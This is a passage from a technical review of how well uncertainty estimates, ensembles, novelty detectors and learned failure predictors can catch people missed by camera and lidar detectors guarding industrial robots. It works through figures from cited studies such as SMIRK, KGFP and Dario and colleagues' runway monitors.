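The fraction is capped at 1. If one of five networks detects a worker with a score of 0.6 and the others produce no box, the final score is 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12. The rule improved calibration because a box from only one network is often false. In a safety monitor, however, it suppresses the evidence that would reveal a missed person, so a designer would have to examine the individual boxes before this step.

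Grouping is also error-prone. Two boxes with an IoU of 0.67, as in the earlier example, would form separate groups even if they surrounded the same person. Yang and colleagues also sometimes found boxes of neighbouring objects in one group, which could hide a worker standing close to another. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that dropout and ensembles performed poorly in crowded driving scenes because the boxes were hard to group. The uncertainty estimates from both methods were mainly overconfident, and additional passes did not help.

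Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used ensembles of four lidar networks to detect cars. They kept a box and calculated its uncertainty only if at least three networks contributed to it. On the nuScenes driving dataset, where the labelled cars include distant and hidden ones, these boxes matched only 39.8% of the labelled cars. The other cars had no uncertainty value, even if one or two networks had found them.

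If no network in the ensemble reports a box at a location, the monitor has no boxes to group and outputs no uncertainty value there. *TRIM* (2026) gives this as the reason confidence alone is not enough to find missed objects.

### When all the networks miss the same person

An ensemble's voting rule determines which detections reach the output. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) distinguishes three rules. Affirmative voting keeps every box that any detector reports, consensus voting keeps those reported by at least half of the detectors, and unanimous voting keeps only those reported by all. The paper illustrates the limits of voting with a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog, in which both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Affirmative voting keeps the person and the bicycle, while unanimous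 voting keeps only the person.

Disagreement between detectors can flag only the bicycle. No voting rule can catch the error on the dog, because all the detectors make it. Nagao and Machida point out that this is true of every error the detectors share. They measure the proportion of objects that at least one detector handles correctly and call it "coverage of errors", which is different from diagnostic coverage (DC).

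How often networks make the same error depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) examines two networks that each fail with probability p. The probability that both fail on the same input is:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Applied to two person detectors, this formula also sets a limit for a disagreement monitor. The second detector can reveal a miss only if it finds the person itself, so the share of the first detector's misses that it can reveal is at most (1 − ρ) × (1 − p). For two detectors that each miss 3% of people, the limits are:

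| Correlation between errors | Misses that both detectors share | Highest possible monitor recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 29% |

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* measured error correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 between networks that classify handwritten letters and 0.65 to 0.74 between networks that classify small photographs. The correlation was hard to reduce below 0.5, even with separate training data and different network designs. These were simple classifiers with error rates of roughly 10% and 30%, so person detectors may behave differently. But if two person detectors had an error correlation of 0.5, the diagnostic coverage from checking whether they disagree would stay below the 60% that ISO 13849-1 requires for its "low" level.

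Darkness can make all the networks in an ensemble fail together. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three person detectors on drone images from two datasets. When the exposure was reduced by 4.5 stops, which leaves less than a twentieth of the light, none of the detectors found anyone. Average precision was also zero, so a lower score threshold would not have helped. On 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were found. This is a preprint by two high-school students, and people seen from a drone are much smaller than workers below a factory camera. The result still shows that an ensemble can agree perfectly while missing everyone. A simple brightness check would have been more informative here than comparing the networks' outputs.

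### What comparisons of detectors have measured

Most comparisons test whether uncertainty separates the correct boxes that a detector reports from the false ones. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues did this for EfficientDet on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They deleted boxes whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold set to keep 95% of the correct boxes. The best combination of score entropy and predicted box variance removed about 72% of the false boxes on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA.

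The paper points out that the method can only lower recall, because it deletes boxes and never adds any. In a robot cell, the 5% of correct boxes it deletes could include workers the detector had found. A designer should therefore keep an uncertain box and slow the arm. Even then, the method does not help when the detector draws no box around a worker.

The study is more encouraging about running time. Monte Carlo dropout took more than five times as long as the plain detector, but its estimate of box uncertainty added almost nothing to the best combination. The researchers assume that noisy images, rather than a shortage of training images, caused most of the false boxes. That reasoning may not apply to missed people, since a shortage of crouching workers in the training data could cause misses without causing false boxes.

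Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Cityscapes, a set of street images, and on a version with artificial fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. Their own method, GroupEnsemble, makes one detection transformer produce five sets of boxes in a single pass. They trained the detectors on eight classes, including people and riders. Each table cell gives the result for clear images, then for foggy ones.

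| Method | Average precision (higher is better) | D-ECE (lower is better) | PDQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 37.8 → 26.1 | 11.8 → 17.1 | 9.4 → 9.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 38.5 → 26.4 | 10.9 → 14.6 | 18.9 → 17.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 38.8 → 26.4 | 9.8 → 12.1 | 19.3 → 17.5 |
| GroupEnsemble | 38.7 → 26.2 | 10.4 → 14.4 | 18.8 → 17.2 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 39.2 → 26.6 | 10.4 → 14.0 | 21.4 → 19.1 |

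The deep ensemble had the best calibration in both conditions, and every uncertainty method roughly doubled PDQ. The PDQ gain is weak evidence of better detection, because PDQ gives credit for estimating the uncertainty in a box's position, which the plain detector cannot do. Average precision rose by at most 1.4 points in clear images and 0.5 in fog, so the methods recovered few additional objects. PDQ also penalizes misses, yet the plain detector's PDQ did not fall in fog, even though its average precision dropped by almost a third. Calibration, PDQ and average precision do not measure how many missed people had high uncertainty.

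Older work has the same emphasis. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) combined deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout for a robotics competition scored by PDQ. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021), YOLOv3's raw score had a calibration error of 0.068 on KITTI, compared with 0.005 for an estimate based on Monte Carlo dropout.

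*Using uncertainty estimation to reduce false positives in liver lesion detection* (2021) used dropout to remove close to 90% of a network's false detections, but could not correct its misses. The missed lesions were so small that later processing steps discarded them as noise.

### Fog, darkness and a new workplace

Poor visibility tends to cause missed detections, the errors these methods handle worst. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) trained detectors on clear images of drones and tested them in artificial fog. The fog mainly increased missed targets rather than false boxes. If steam in a hall has the same effect on person detection, the remaining boxes may look reliable while the detector misses more and more workers.

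Some uncertainty estimates become more useful in unfamiliar conditions. *Ev-YOLO* (2026), an evidential version of YOLOv8, separated correct from wrong boxes better when the test images differed from the training images. This result also covers only the boxes the detector reported, not the people it missed.

Kraus and Dietmayer's experiment allows a comparison between uncertainty methods and better training data. They measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several levels of false boxes:

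| Training images | Detector | Miss rate by day | Miss rate by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Plain | 11.0% | 24.2% |
| Day | With box variance and dropout | 10.7% | 22.7% |
| Day and night | Plain | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Day and night | With box variance and dropout | 10.3% | 14.5% |

Adding night images to the training set lowered the plain detector's night miss rate by about 9 points. For the detector trained on day images, box variance and dropout together lowered the night miss rate by 1.5 points, while dropout alone raised it slightly. The study counted how many pedestrians each detector missed but did not test whether an uncertainty alarm would have caught them.

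An alarm threshold may also stop working when conditions change. Patel and Jung chose thresholds under one condition and used them unchanged under another. In one test, the threshold kept wrong boxes to about 9% of accepted boxes per frame in clear weather, but the share rose to 17% in rain. AUROC did not reveal the problem, since it rose from 0.84 to 0.86. In another test, they applied a box-disagreement threshold chosen on nuScenes to KITTI, with a separate ensemble trained for each dataset. Disagreement was generally lower on KITTI, so the threshold let through about 25% of the wrong boxes instead of 8%, although AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

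These figures come from cars and treat each frame as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of 240 tests gave a definite result. For a robot cell, a good AUROC from another factory therefore does not justify reusing that factory's threshold. The developer has to test the threshold itself at the new site.

### Borderline candidates and confident misses

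Uncertainty signals are most likely to reveal a missed person when the detector has almost found them. The half-hidden operator has a candidate box with a score of 0.18, which a monitor can read with little extra computation. Box variance may add information. Kraus and Dietmayer found that the predicted variance of a pedestrian's width and height increased with the amount of the body that was hidden, with correlations of up to 0.50. The spread between dropout passes showed no such relationship. An ensemble with affirmative voting can report a worker whom only one member finds, but it also produces more false boxes.

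In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' pedestrian results, at most 90% of the missed people had a low-scoring box. A monitor that used scores alone would therefore overlook at least a tenth of the missed people, even if it recognised every such box without error. Real monitors would do worse because, as Hall and colleagues found, most low-scoring boxes are false.

Confidence scores and ensemble disagreement are least likely to reveal a crouching worker whom the network confidently treats as floor. The person score is close to zero, the evidence for background is high, and networks trained on similar images may all agree. Model uncertainty should be high here, but dropout and ensembles only approximate it. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* notes that dropout tends to underestimate this uncertainty and describes ensembles as one of the strongest methods when conditions change.

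Kassem Sbeyti, Kraus, Yang and their co-authors do not report what share of missed people would have triggered an uncertainty alarm, so their results provide no monitor recall to compare with a DC band. Predicting misses from uncertainty is possible in principle, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier method that attempts it. A direct test would start from the labelled people, as Kraus and Dietmayer did when they studied occlusion. For each person the detector missed, testers would record the highest score, the box variance and the disagreement at that person's location, and compare them with the same values for empty floor.

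## Does an unfamiliar image mean an unreliable detector?

A novelty detector compares the current image with the person detector's training data. It can therefore raise an alarm even when the person detector outputs no boxes and all networks in an ensemble give the same result. If steam fills the robot cell and the training images contained none, the person detector may still indicate with high confidence that the floor is empty, but a novelty detector could stop the arm because the image is unusual.

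The method assumes that a network works well on images like its training data and poorly on others. The number of missed people it can reveal depends on how often this assumption holds for individual images.

### How novelty detectors measure unfamiliarity

Most methods compare the features that the network computes from an image. The Mahalanobis distance treats the features of the training images as a cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For an image with features z:

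d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If the features vary independently, a monitor calculates the squared distance d² by dividing each feature's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose a network has only two features, the first with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, 1% of training images have a d² above −2 ln 0.01, or 9.21, which can serve as the alarm threshold.

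| Image | Features | d² | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam over the floor | 12 and 5.8 | 1.0 + 13.0 = 14.0 | Yes |
| A stack of bright new pallets | 15 and 4.0 | 6.3 + 0 = 6.3 | No |
| A worker crouching beside the conveyor | 11 and 4.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4 | No |

The pallets move the features farther from the mean than the steam does, but mostly along a feature that already varies a lot in training. Even in familiar conditions, this threshold flags 1% of images, or about one every ten seconds for a camera that records ten images a second. Real networks have hundreds of features that seldom follow a normal distribution, so developers usually set the threshold using images they kept out of training.

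A single cloud can describe the training features poorly. If the training images come from a bright day shift and a dark night shift, the mean lies between the two groups, where there may be no images. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem by storing the training features and measuring the distance to the closest ones, but they need more memory and computation.

Other methods look for unusual combinations of feature values. If two features always rise and fall together in training, an image in which one is high and the other is low is suspicious, even if each value is ordinary. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. It converts the length of this residual into the output for an additional class, so a larger residual makes the known classes less probable.

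The energy score uses the network's final outputs before it converts them into probabilities. For a network with one output for "person" and one for "background":

energy = −ln(e^z_person + e^z_background)

When a detector computes separate outputs for person and background, the person score depends only on the difference between them, but the energy also depends on their size. Outputs of 1 for person and 6 for background give a score of 0.7% and an energy of −6.0. Outputs of −4 and 1 give the same score but an energy of −1.0, which suggests a less familiar input. However, many detectors that look only for people compute a single output z, which in effect fixes the background output at zero. The energy is then −ln(1 + e^z), which ranks candidates exactly as the score does, so it adds no information.

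An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It learns to do this for the training images, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction indicates that the image is unfamiliar.

Dario and colleagues note that most of these methods originated in image classification, where the network assigns one label to a whole picture, and that few exist for object detection. A developer who adapts them has to choose between scoring the whole image and scoring each reported box. Only a whole-image score can help a person the detector missed, because that person has no box to score. But a crouching worker who occupies 60 by 80 pixels of a 640 by 480 image fills only 1.6% of it.

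### Familiar or unfamiliar, found or missed

Whether an image is familiar and whether the detector finds the person are separate questions, which gives four cases:

| | Detector finds the person | Detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | An upright worker in normal light. There is no alarm and no danger. | A crouching worker whom the network treats as floor. There is no alarm and the arm keeps moving. |
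| **Unfamiliar image** | A clearly visible worker in a new type of overall. The arm stops needlessly. | A worker in steam. The alarm stops the arm. |

A perfect novelty detector would flag every unfamiliar image and no others. Its recall as a monitor would be the share of the person detector's misses that occur in unfamiliar images. If 70 of 100 missed workers were in familiar images, recall would be 30%. Its false-alarm rate would be the share of correctly handled situations that are unfamiliar. A more robust person detector would therefore cause more needless stops, because it would find people in more of the unfamiliar images, which the monitor would still flag.

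### The case for testing monitors on errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should stop judging monitors by how well they recognise novelty. Safety depends instead on the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. Retraining the network changes this set, but the usual tests for novelty depend only on the task and the training data.

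They also object that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. In their example, a network classifies small photographs with 93.7% accuracy, which falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they increase the brightness in three steps. It is unclear whether images at the first step, most of which the network still classifies correctly, should count as unfamiliar. They also cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie mathematically between the training images, so only the training images are certainly in-distribution.

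To test whether novelty could nevertheless serve as a proxy for error, they simulated a perfect novelty detector by rejecting exactly the images they knew to be unfamiliar, then counted the remaining classification errors. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained unknown classes, three contained images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to mislead a network. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 experiments.

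For unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was even lower for altered images and attacks, where the perfect detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

Even 93% is likely to be optimistic for a factory, because the result depends on how many test images are unfamiliar. If half the images show unknown classes, a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on known classes gets all of that half wrong and 6.3% of the other half. A perfect novelty detector would catch 1 / 1.063, or 94%, of those errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the same detector would catch 14%, because most errors occur in familiar images. A robot cell that looks much the same every day would resemble the second case.

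Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting novelty or detecting errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, encloses the training features in the smallest boxes that contain them and rejects anything outside. It caught the largest share of errors but did not show this advantage when scored on novelty. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

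These experiments tested classifiers on small images, so the percentages do not apply to person detectors. The distinction between novelty and error still applies to them, because it follows from the definitions.

### Guarding the conditions of the test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, justifies novelty detection differently. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, holds only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. If developers tested a person detector in a lit hall with a fixed camera, the measured miss rate is weak evidence of how often the detector will miss people after someone moves the camera. Monitoring during operation checks whether the design assumptions still hold.

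On this view, a novelty alarm means that the test results may no longer apply, whether or not the detector has missed anyone. Stopping the arm for novelty that turns out to be harmless is then a reasonable precaution, because nobody had shown beforehand that it was harmless. But this argument does not establish the monitor's recall. Stopping for novelty helps keep the detector in conditions where the measured miss rate applies, and that rate already includes all the crouching workers whom the detector missed in familiar images.

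Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to distinguish three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data has too few examples. A third sign has enough examples, but the network failed to learn it because of how the developers configured the training. The review applies the term "out-of-distribution" broadly, to all three. A comparison with the training data could reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the third, which appeared often in training. In the robot cell, an outdoor loading bay would correspond to the Chinese sign, and a crouching worker could correspond to either of the others.

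Conditions can also change without any single image looking new. In the earlier example of a maintenance week, the training images may have included each posture, so a novelty detector that examines one image at a time might not raise an alarm even as the person detector misses people far more often. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the mix of images over hours or days with the mix in the test data. Guérin and colleagues accept this kind of use and suggest calling a *set* of images out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This would suit a check for gradual decline better than an emergency stop.

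Hodge and colleagues also call for an update strategy, which sets out how to respond immediately to an alarm, assess its effect on safety and correct the cause. In the robot cell, that could mean stopping the arm, collecting images of the new conditions and testing the detector on them before production resumes.

### Defining novelty by what the models can handle

Another proposal defines novelty in terms of reliability. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. If an eagle appears in the corner of an image and the training data contained no eagles, the image could not have come from the training distribution, but the network should still give a good estimate. Listing the permitted conditions is also inadequate, because one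 can always add another condition, and no finite training set covers them all.

Valentin instead considers many models that developers could have obtained by retraining with different random starting weights, architectures or selections of the data. An input is in-distribution if:

- a true answer exists,
- the models' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be well calibrated or to cover the true answer, and
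- the models' predictions are close to each other.

Every other input is out-of-distribution. The eagle no longer matters if all the models ignore it. In the robot cell, an image of a worker in a new overall would count as familiar if every retrained detector found the worker, avoiding a needless stop. An image of a floor entirely hidden by steam would fail the first condition because it does not contain enough information to tell whether anyone is there.

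The definition is hard to apply during operation. Calibration can only be measured over many cases with known answers, so a monitor cannot check it on one new image. A monitor can measure agreement, but Valentin shows that models can agree and still be wrong. Linear models trained on the same data tend to give the same answer far from that data because they all extend the same straight line. Networks whose final step limits the output to values near 1 can also agree, even if their internal values differ widely. He proposes more diverse ensembles, for example ones that use different activation functions (the formulas that each layer applies to its values). If all the detectors in an ensemble classify a crouching worker as floor, their disagreement cannot reveal the error.

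One of his tests could be useful for a person detector. Developers remove one combination of characteristics from the training set, such as crouching people in white suits, but keep crouching people in other clothes and upright people in white suits. They then retrain the network and measure whether it handles the missing combination nearly as well as the rest. A large drop in performance would show that seeing each characteristic separately in training did not prepare the network for the combination.

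### Three monitors for a runway detector

The landing study by Dario and colleagues compares the kinds of monitor on one object detector. They trained a small YOLOv5 network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error in 20.2% of the test images.

They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the planned approach. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and raised an alarm if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The third was a box-based monitor like those Guérin and colleagues tested. It compared the network's outputs just before the final step with those from correct detections.

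The shares below follow from the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost that the study reports.

| Monitor | Images with errors that it flagged | Correct images that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network outputs | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

On ordinary images, the novelty monitor was barely better than chance, because an alarm that went off at random for 19% of images would catch 19% of the errors. The monitor that used the network's outputs caught the same share of errors as the novelty monitor, with fewer than half the false alarms.

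Combining the monitors nearly adds up their individual gains, from which Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because unrelated alarms overlap little even when they carry almost no information about errors. Three monitors with these rates, raising alarms independently, would together flag 51% of the images with errors and 40% of the correct ones, close to what the study found.

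In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images with fog, blur, noise and brightness changes, each at three levels. Each cell in the last two columns gives the share of images with errors that the monitor flagged, then the share of correct images that it flagged.

| Disturbance | Images with errors | Image properties | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
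| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In heavy fog, the novelty monitor responded to the fog rather than to detector errors and rejected almost everything, although the detector was still right in 71% of the images. Rejecting everything makes sense under strong noise, where the detector failed in four images out of five. Frosted blur nearly doubled the errors but changed the four image properties the monitor uses so little that it flagged fewer of the images the detector got wrong than of those it got right. The monitor of network outputs did worst under strong noise, which affected the values it relied on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out disturbed images first. They also consider the false-alarm rates too high for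 safety-critical use.

A runway detector is easier to monitor than a person detector, partly because every test image contains exactly one runway. An empty output is therefore suspicious, whereas most images of a robot cell contain nobody. The study also counts false boxes as errors. Its result for image properties probably applies to person detectors too, because a worker who crouches hardly changes the brightness of the whole picture. A monitor based on image properties could detect that the lights have failed, but not that someone is kneeling beside the conveyor.

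### A novelty check that removed people

SMIRK, an earlier demonstrator, shows how a system's response to unfamiliar images can reduce safety. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes this pedestrian emergency-braking system, built for a car in a simulator, and presents a complete safety case for its learned component. A YOLOv5 network detected pedestrians, and an autoencoder then checked each detection. The system rejected the object as an anomaly if the average squared difference between the picture and the autoencoder's reconstruction exceeded 0.004.

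The check was meant to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes for something that is not a person. It was not meant to find missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which showed promise for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone, so they switched to the area around each detected box.

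They tested the system on a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training, as well as on cubes and pyramids. The counts are for images in which the object was within 80 metres:

| | False boxes | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 330 | 210 |
| Detector with autoencoder | 23 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder removed 93% of the false boxes, including all the cubes and pyramids, but misses rose fourteenfold. Most of the new misses were of the construction worker, the only man in this part of the data. Over all distances, misses of adult men rose from 54 to 2,600. The detector had found the worker in almost every image, but the autoencoder rejected him because he looked unlike the people in the training data. Misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87.

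The system still met its requirements. Within 50 metres, it missed pedestrians in 3.2% of images, below the 7% limit. Without the autoencoder, it would have exceeded the limit on false boxes. In simulated drives, the car braked in all four scenarios with the construction worker, although four runs are too few to rule out a problem. The thousands of misses are not independent, because they come from successive images of the same figure.

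Of the four cases, the construction worker belongs to the one where the detector finds a person in an unfamiliar image. A monitor that stopped the machine would have caused a false alarm, but SMIRK discarded the correct detection, so the person was missed. SMIRK also kept treating a rejected object as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection could make it ignore a person for the rest of the encounter. In a robot cell, the arm should slow down when the monitor flags an unfamiliar object.

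SMIRK's autoencoder also could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone nearby. Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects closer than ten metres. That would matter in the factory cell, where everyone in danger from the arm is likely to be within that distance.

### Benchmarks with people in the wrong place

Published scores for novelty detectors can be misleading even as measures of novelty. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard novelty benchmark for object detectors. Researchers run a detector on images that should contain none of the classes it was trained to find, and count every box it draws there as wrong. They then measure how well a novelty score separates these boxes from those on ordinary test images.

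The supposedly unfamiliar images contain people, some labeled and some not, even though "person" was one of the classes the detector was trained on. If the detector finds one of these people, the benchmark counts the detection as an error and gives the monitor credit for rejecting it. A method could therefore score higher by making the same mistake SMIRK made with the construction worker.

The benchmark also leaves out anything the detector misses, because AUROC compares only the boxes the detector produces. In one combination of training and test data, the detector produced no box in 59% of the unfamiliar images, so the published scores for that part are based on about 40% of them.

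Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and sorted the rest by how closely they resemble the training data. They also added measures such as the share of unknown objects that a method finds. Detectors located unknown objects more easily when the objects resembled a known class, but also mistook them for that class more often. They were more likely to draw no box around objects that looked very different. The corrected benchmark is a fairer test of novelty, but its unfamiliar images now contain no people, so it cannot measure how many missed people a monitor would catch.

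Image classifiers have a related problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) warns that benchmarks often take their unfamiliar images from a different source, which may add differences in appearance that a novelty detector can exploit. It starts instead from 2,597 images in a standard test set that, on re-examination, could not be assigned to any of the set's 1,000 classes. A factory could make the same mistake by photographing its unusual situations with a phone. The novelty detector might then learn to recognise the phone's images and miss the same situations when the cell's own camera records them.

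To test a monitor for a person detector, the images should show people in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with labels for whether the detector found them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* comes closer to this. It labels an image unsafe when YOLOv8 doesn't detect every person in it, and it adds six unfamiliar visual styles, from bad weather to cartoons.

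## Can a second model catch what the detector missed?

Novelty detectors measure how unusual an image is, which is only indirect evidence that the person detector has missed someone. Two other kinds of monitor look for misses directly. A failure predictor is a network trained on images labeled by whether the detector missed anyone. A cross-check searches the same scene differently, for example by looking for hands and feet or by using another sensor, and raises an alarm when its result conflicts with the detector's.

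Either kind can share the detector's blind spots, especially if it learned from similar images.

### Training a network on past misses

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), published in March 2026, describes a failure predictor for the YOLOv8 detector. To create the training labels, the researchers ran YOLOv8 on COCO photographs. They labelled an image unsafe if at least one person had no matching box with both a score and an IoU of at least 0.5, and safe otherwise. They used 64,115 images to train the predictor and choose its alarm threshold, and tested it on another 2,693 images containing 10,777 labelled people.

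The predictor compares YOLOv8's internal features with a description of the image from DINO, a foundation model, meaning a large network trained for general use. DINO learned from unlabelled images and summarises each image in 768 numbers. The comparison has four steps:

1. A small network merges YOLOv8's features from three resolutions, which correspond to small, medium and large objects.
2. Further layers combine these features across the whole image and add information from DINO's summary.
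3. Two encoders reduce the result and DINO's original summary to 64 numbers each, giving the vectors a and b.
4. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The researchers left YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged and trained only the parts in between, so that the vectors point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, meaning the angle between the vectors is less than about 33 degrees. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always close to a right angle, so the researchers expect the monitor to raise an alarm by default when an input is unfamiliar to either model.

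One comparison set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and measured what share of the people in accepted images YOLOv8 had found. GRAM, one of the novelty detectors it included, checks whether features vary together as they did in training.

| Monitor | AUROC for safe and unsafe images | Share of people found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 65.1% |
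| GRAM | 0.525 | 65.4% |
| ViM | 0.533 | 65.5% |
| Classifier using only DINO's summary | – | 69.1% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 84.5% |

The three novelty detectors were barely better than chance, because most misses occurred in images that resembled the training data. They were also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted them only on safe images, with no examples of misses. The classifier that used only DINO's summary learned from the same labels as KGFP but performed much worse. YOLOv8's own features therefore contain information about its misses that a general description of the image lacks. The angle matters less than these features, since the share of people found in accepted images fell only to 83.7% when the researchers replaced it with an ordinary classifier.

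The test is easier than a robot cell in one respect. Its images contain four people on average, and the detector is more likely to miss at least one person when an image contains more people. The predictor could therefore do well partly by recognising crowds, which would not help when a single operator enters the cell. All the images also appear to contain people, so the test does not show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm over an empty floor.

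The false-alarm rate may also differ from 5% in operation, because the researchers trained the predictor and set its threshold on the same COCO images used to train YOLOv8. YOLOv8 probably makes fewer mistakes on those images than on new ones.

### From people found to misses caught

According to the paper, the monitor reduces missed people by 56.6%. YOLOv8 misses 35.7% of people in the full test set and 15.5% in accepted images, and the second rate is 56.6% lower than the first. This is not the monitor recall, because accepted images contain only some of the people. If a is the share of all people who appear in accepted images, and every missed person in a rejected image counts as caught, then:

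monitor recall = 1 − (0.155 × a) / 0.357

In the full test set, YOLOv8 misses about 3,850 people. The following table shows how many of them remain uncaught for different values of a:

| People who appear in accepted images | Uncaught misses | Monitor recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,670 | 57% |
| 76% | 1,270 | 67% |
| 50% | 840 | 78% |

Accepted images cannot contain more people than the full set, so monitor recall is at least 56.6%. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people in the full set and 84.5% of those in accepted images. The people it found in accepted images cannot outnumber those it found overall, so accepted images contain at most 64.3 / 84.5, or 76%, of all people. This raises the minimum to 67% of the people YOLOv8 missed. The paper does not report the actual share of people in accepted images, so the exact recall could be higher.

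A monitor that rejects images at random shows why the two measures differ. If it rejected half of them, it would catch about half of the missed people, but the miss rate in the accepted images would stay at about 35.7%, which is no improvement by the paper's measure.

### The predictor under unfamiliar conditions

The researchers also tested the monitor on COCO-O, which contains images in six unfamiliar styles. They kept the alarm threshold they had chosen using ordinary photographs.

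| Images | People found without the monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of all six styles | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives recall as 85% on both ordinary images and novel domains, but its results show 34.2% on the novel ones. In bad weather, the same calculation as before guarantees only that the monitor caught at least 22% of missed people. The monitor's AUROC over the six styles was still 0.803, so it could rank safe and unsafe images fairly well. Part of the problem may be the threshold, which would need adjusting for each workplace.

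The tattoo results cast doubt on the idea that unfamiliar images trigger an alarm by default. In the tattoo images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 missed 88% of the people. Both models can apparently process an unusual image and still produce a small angle.

KGFP shares some of the detector's blind spots, since it uses the same camera image and part of its input comes from YOLOv8. DINO adds features learned in different training, which could help with a posture that YOLOv8 handles badly. But the predictor has to learn which combinations of features accompany a miss. If its training images include no misses of people in hooded white suits, it may not raise an alarm when YOLOv8 misses a worker dressed that way. It also learned the errors of one version of YOLOv8, so developers would have to create new labels after retraining the detector.

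Running DINO beside YOLOv8 also adds considerable computation. The researchers did not measure the delay, but they suggest checking only some video frames.

### Following a lidar detector over time

*TRIM* (October 2026) applies failure prediction to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It monitors CenterPoint, a detector used on road vehicles to find eight classes of road user, including pedestrians, cyclists and lorries.

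CenterPoint computes hundreds of feature maps of the area around the car. TRIM reduces each map to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its best version uses 384 maps, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then takes these numbers from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed something in the latest frame.

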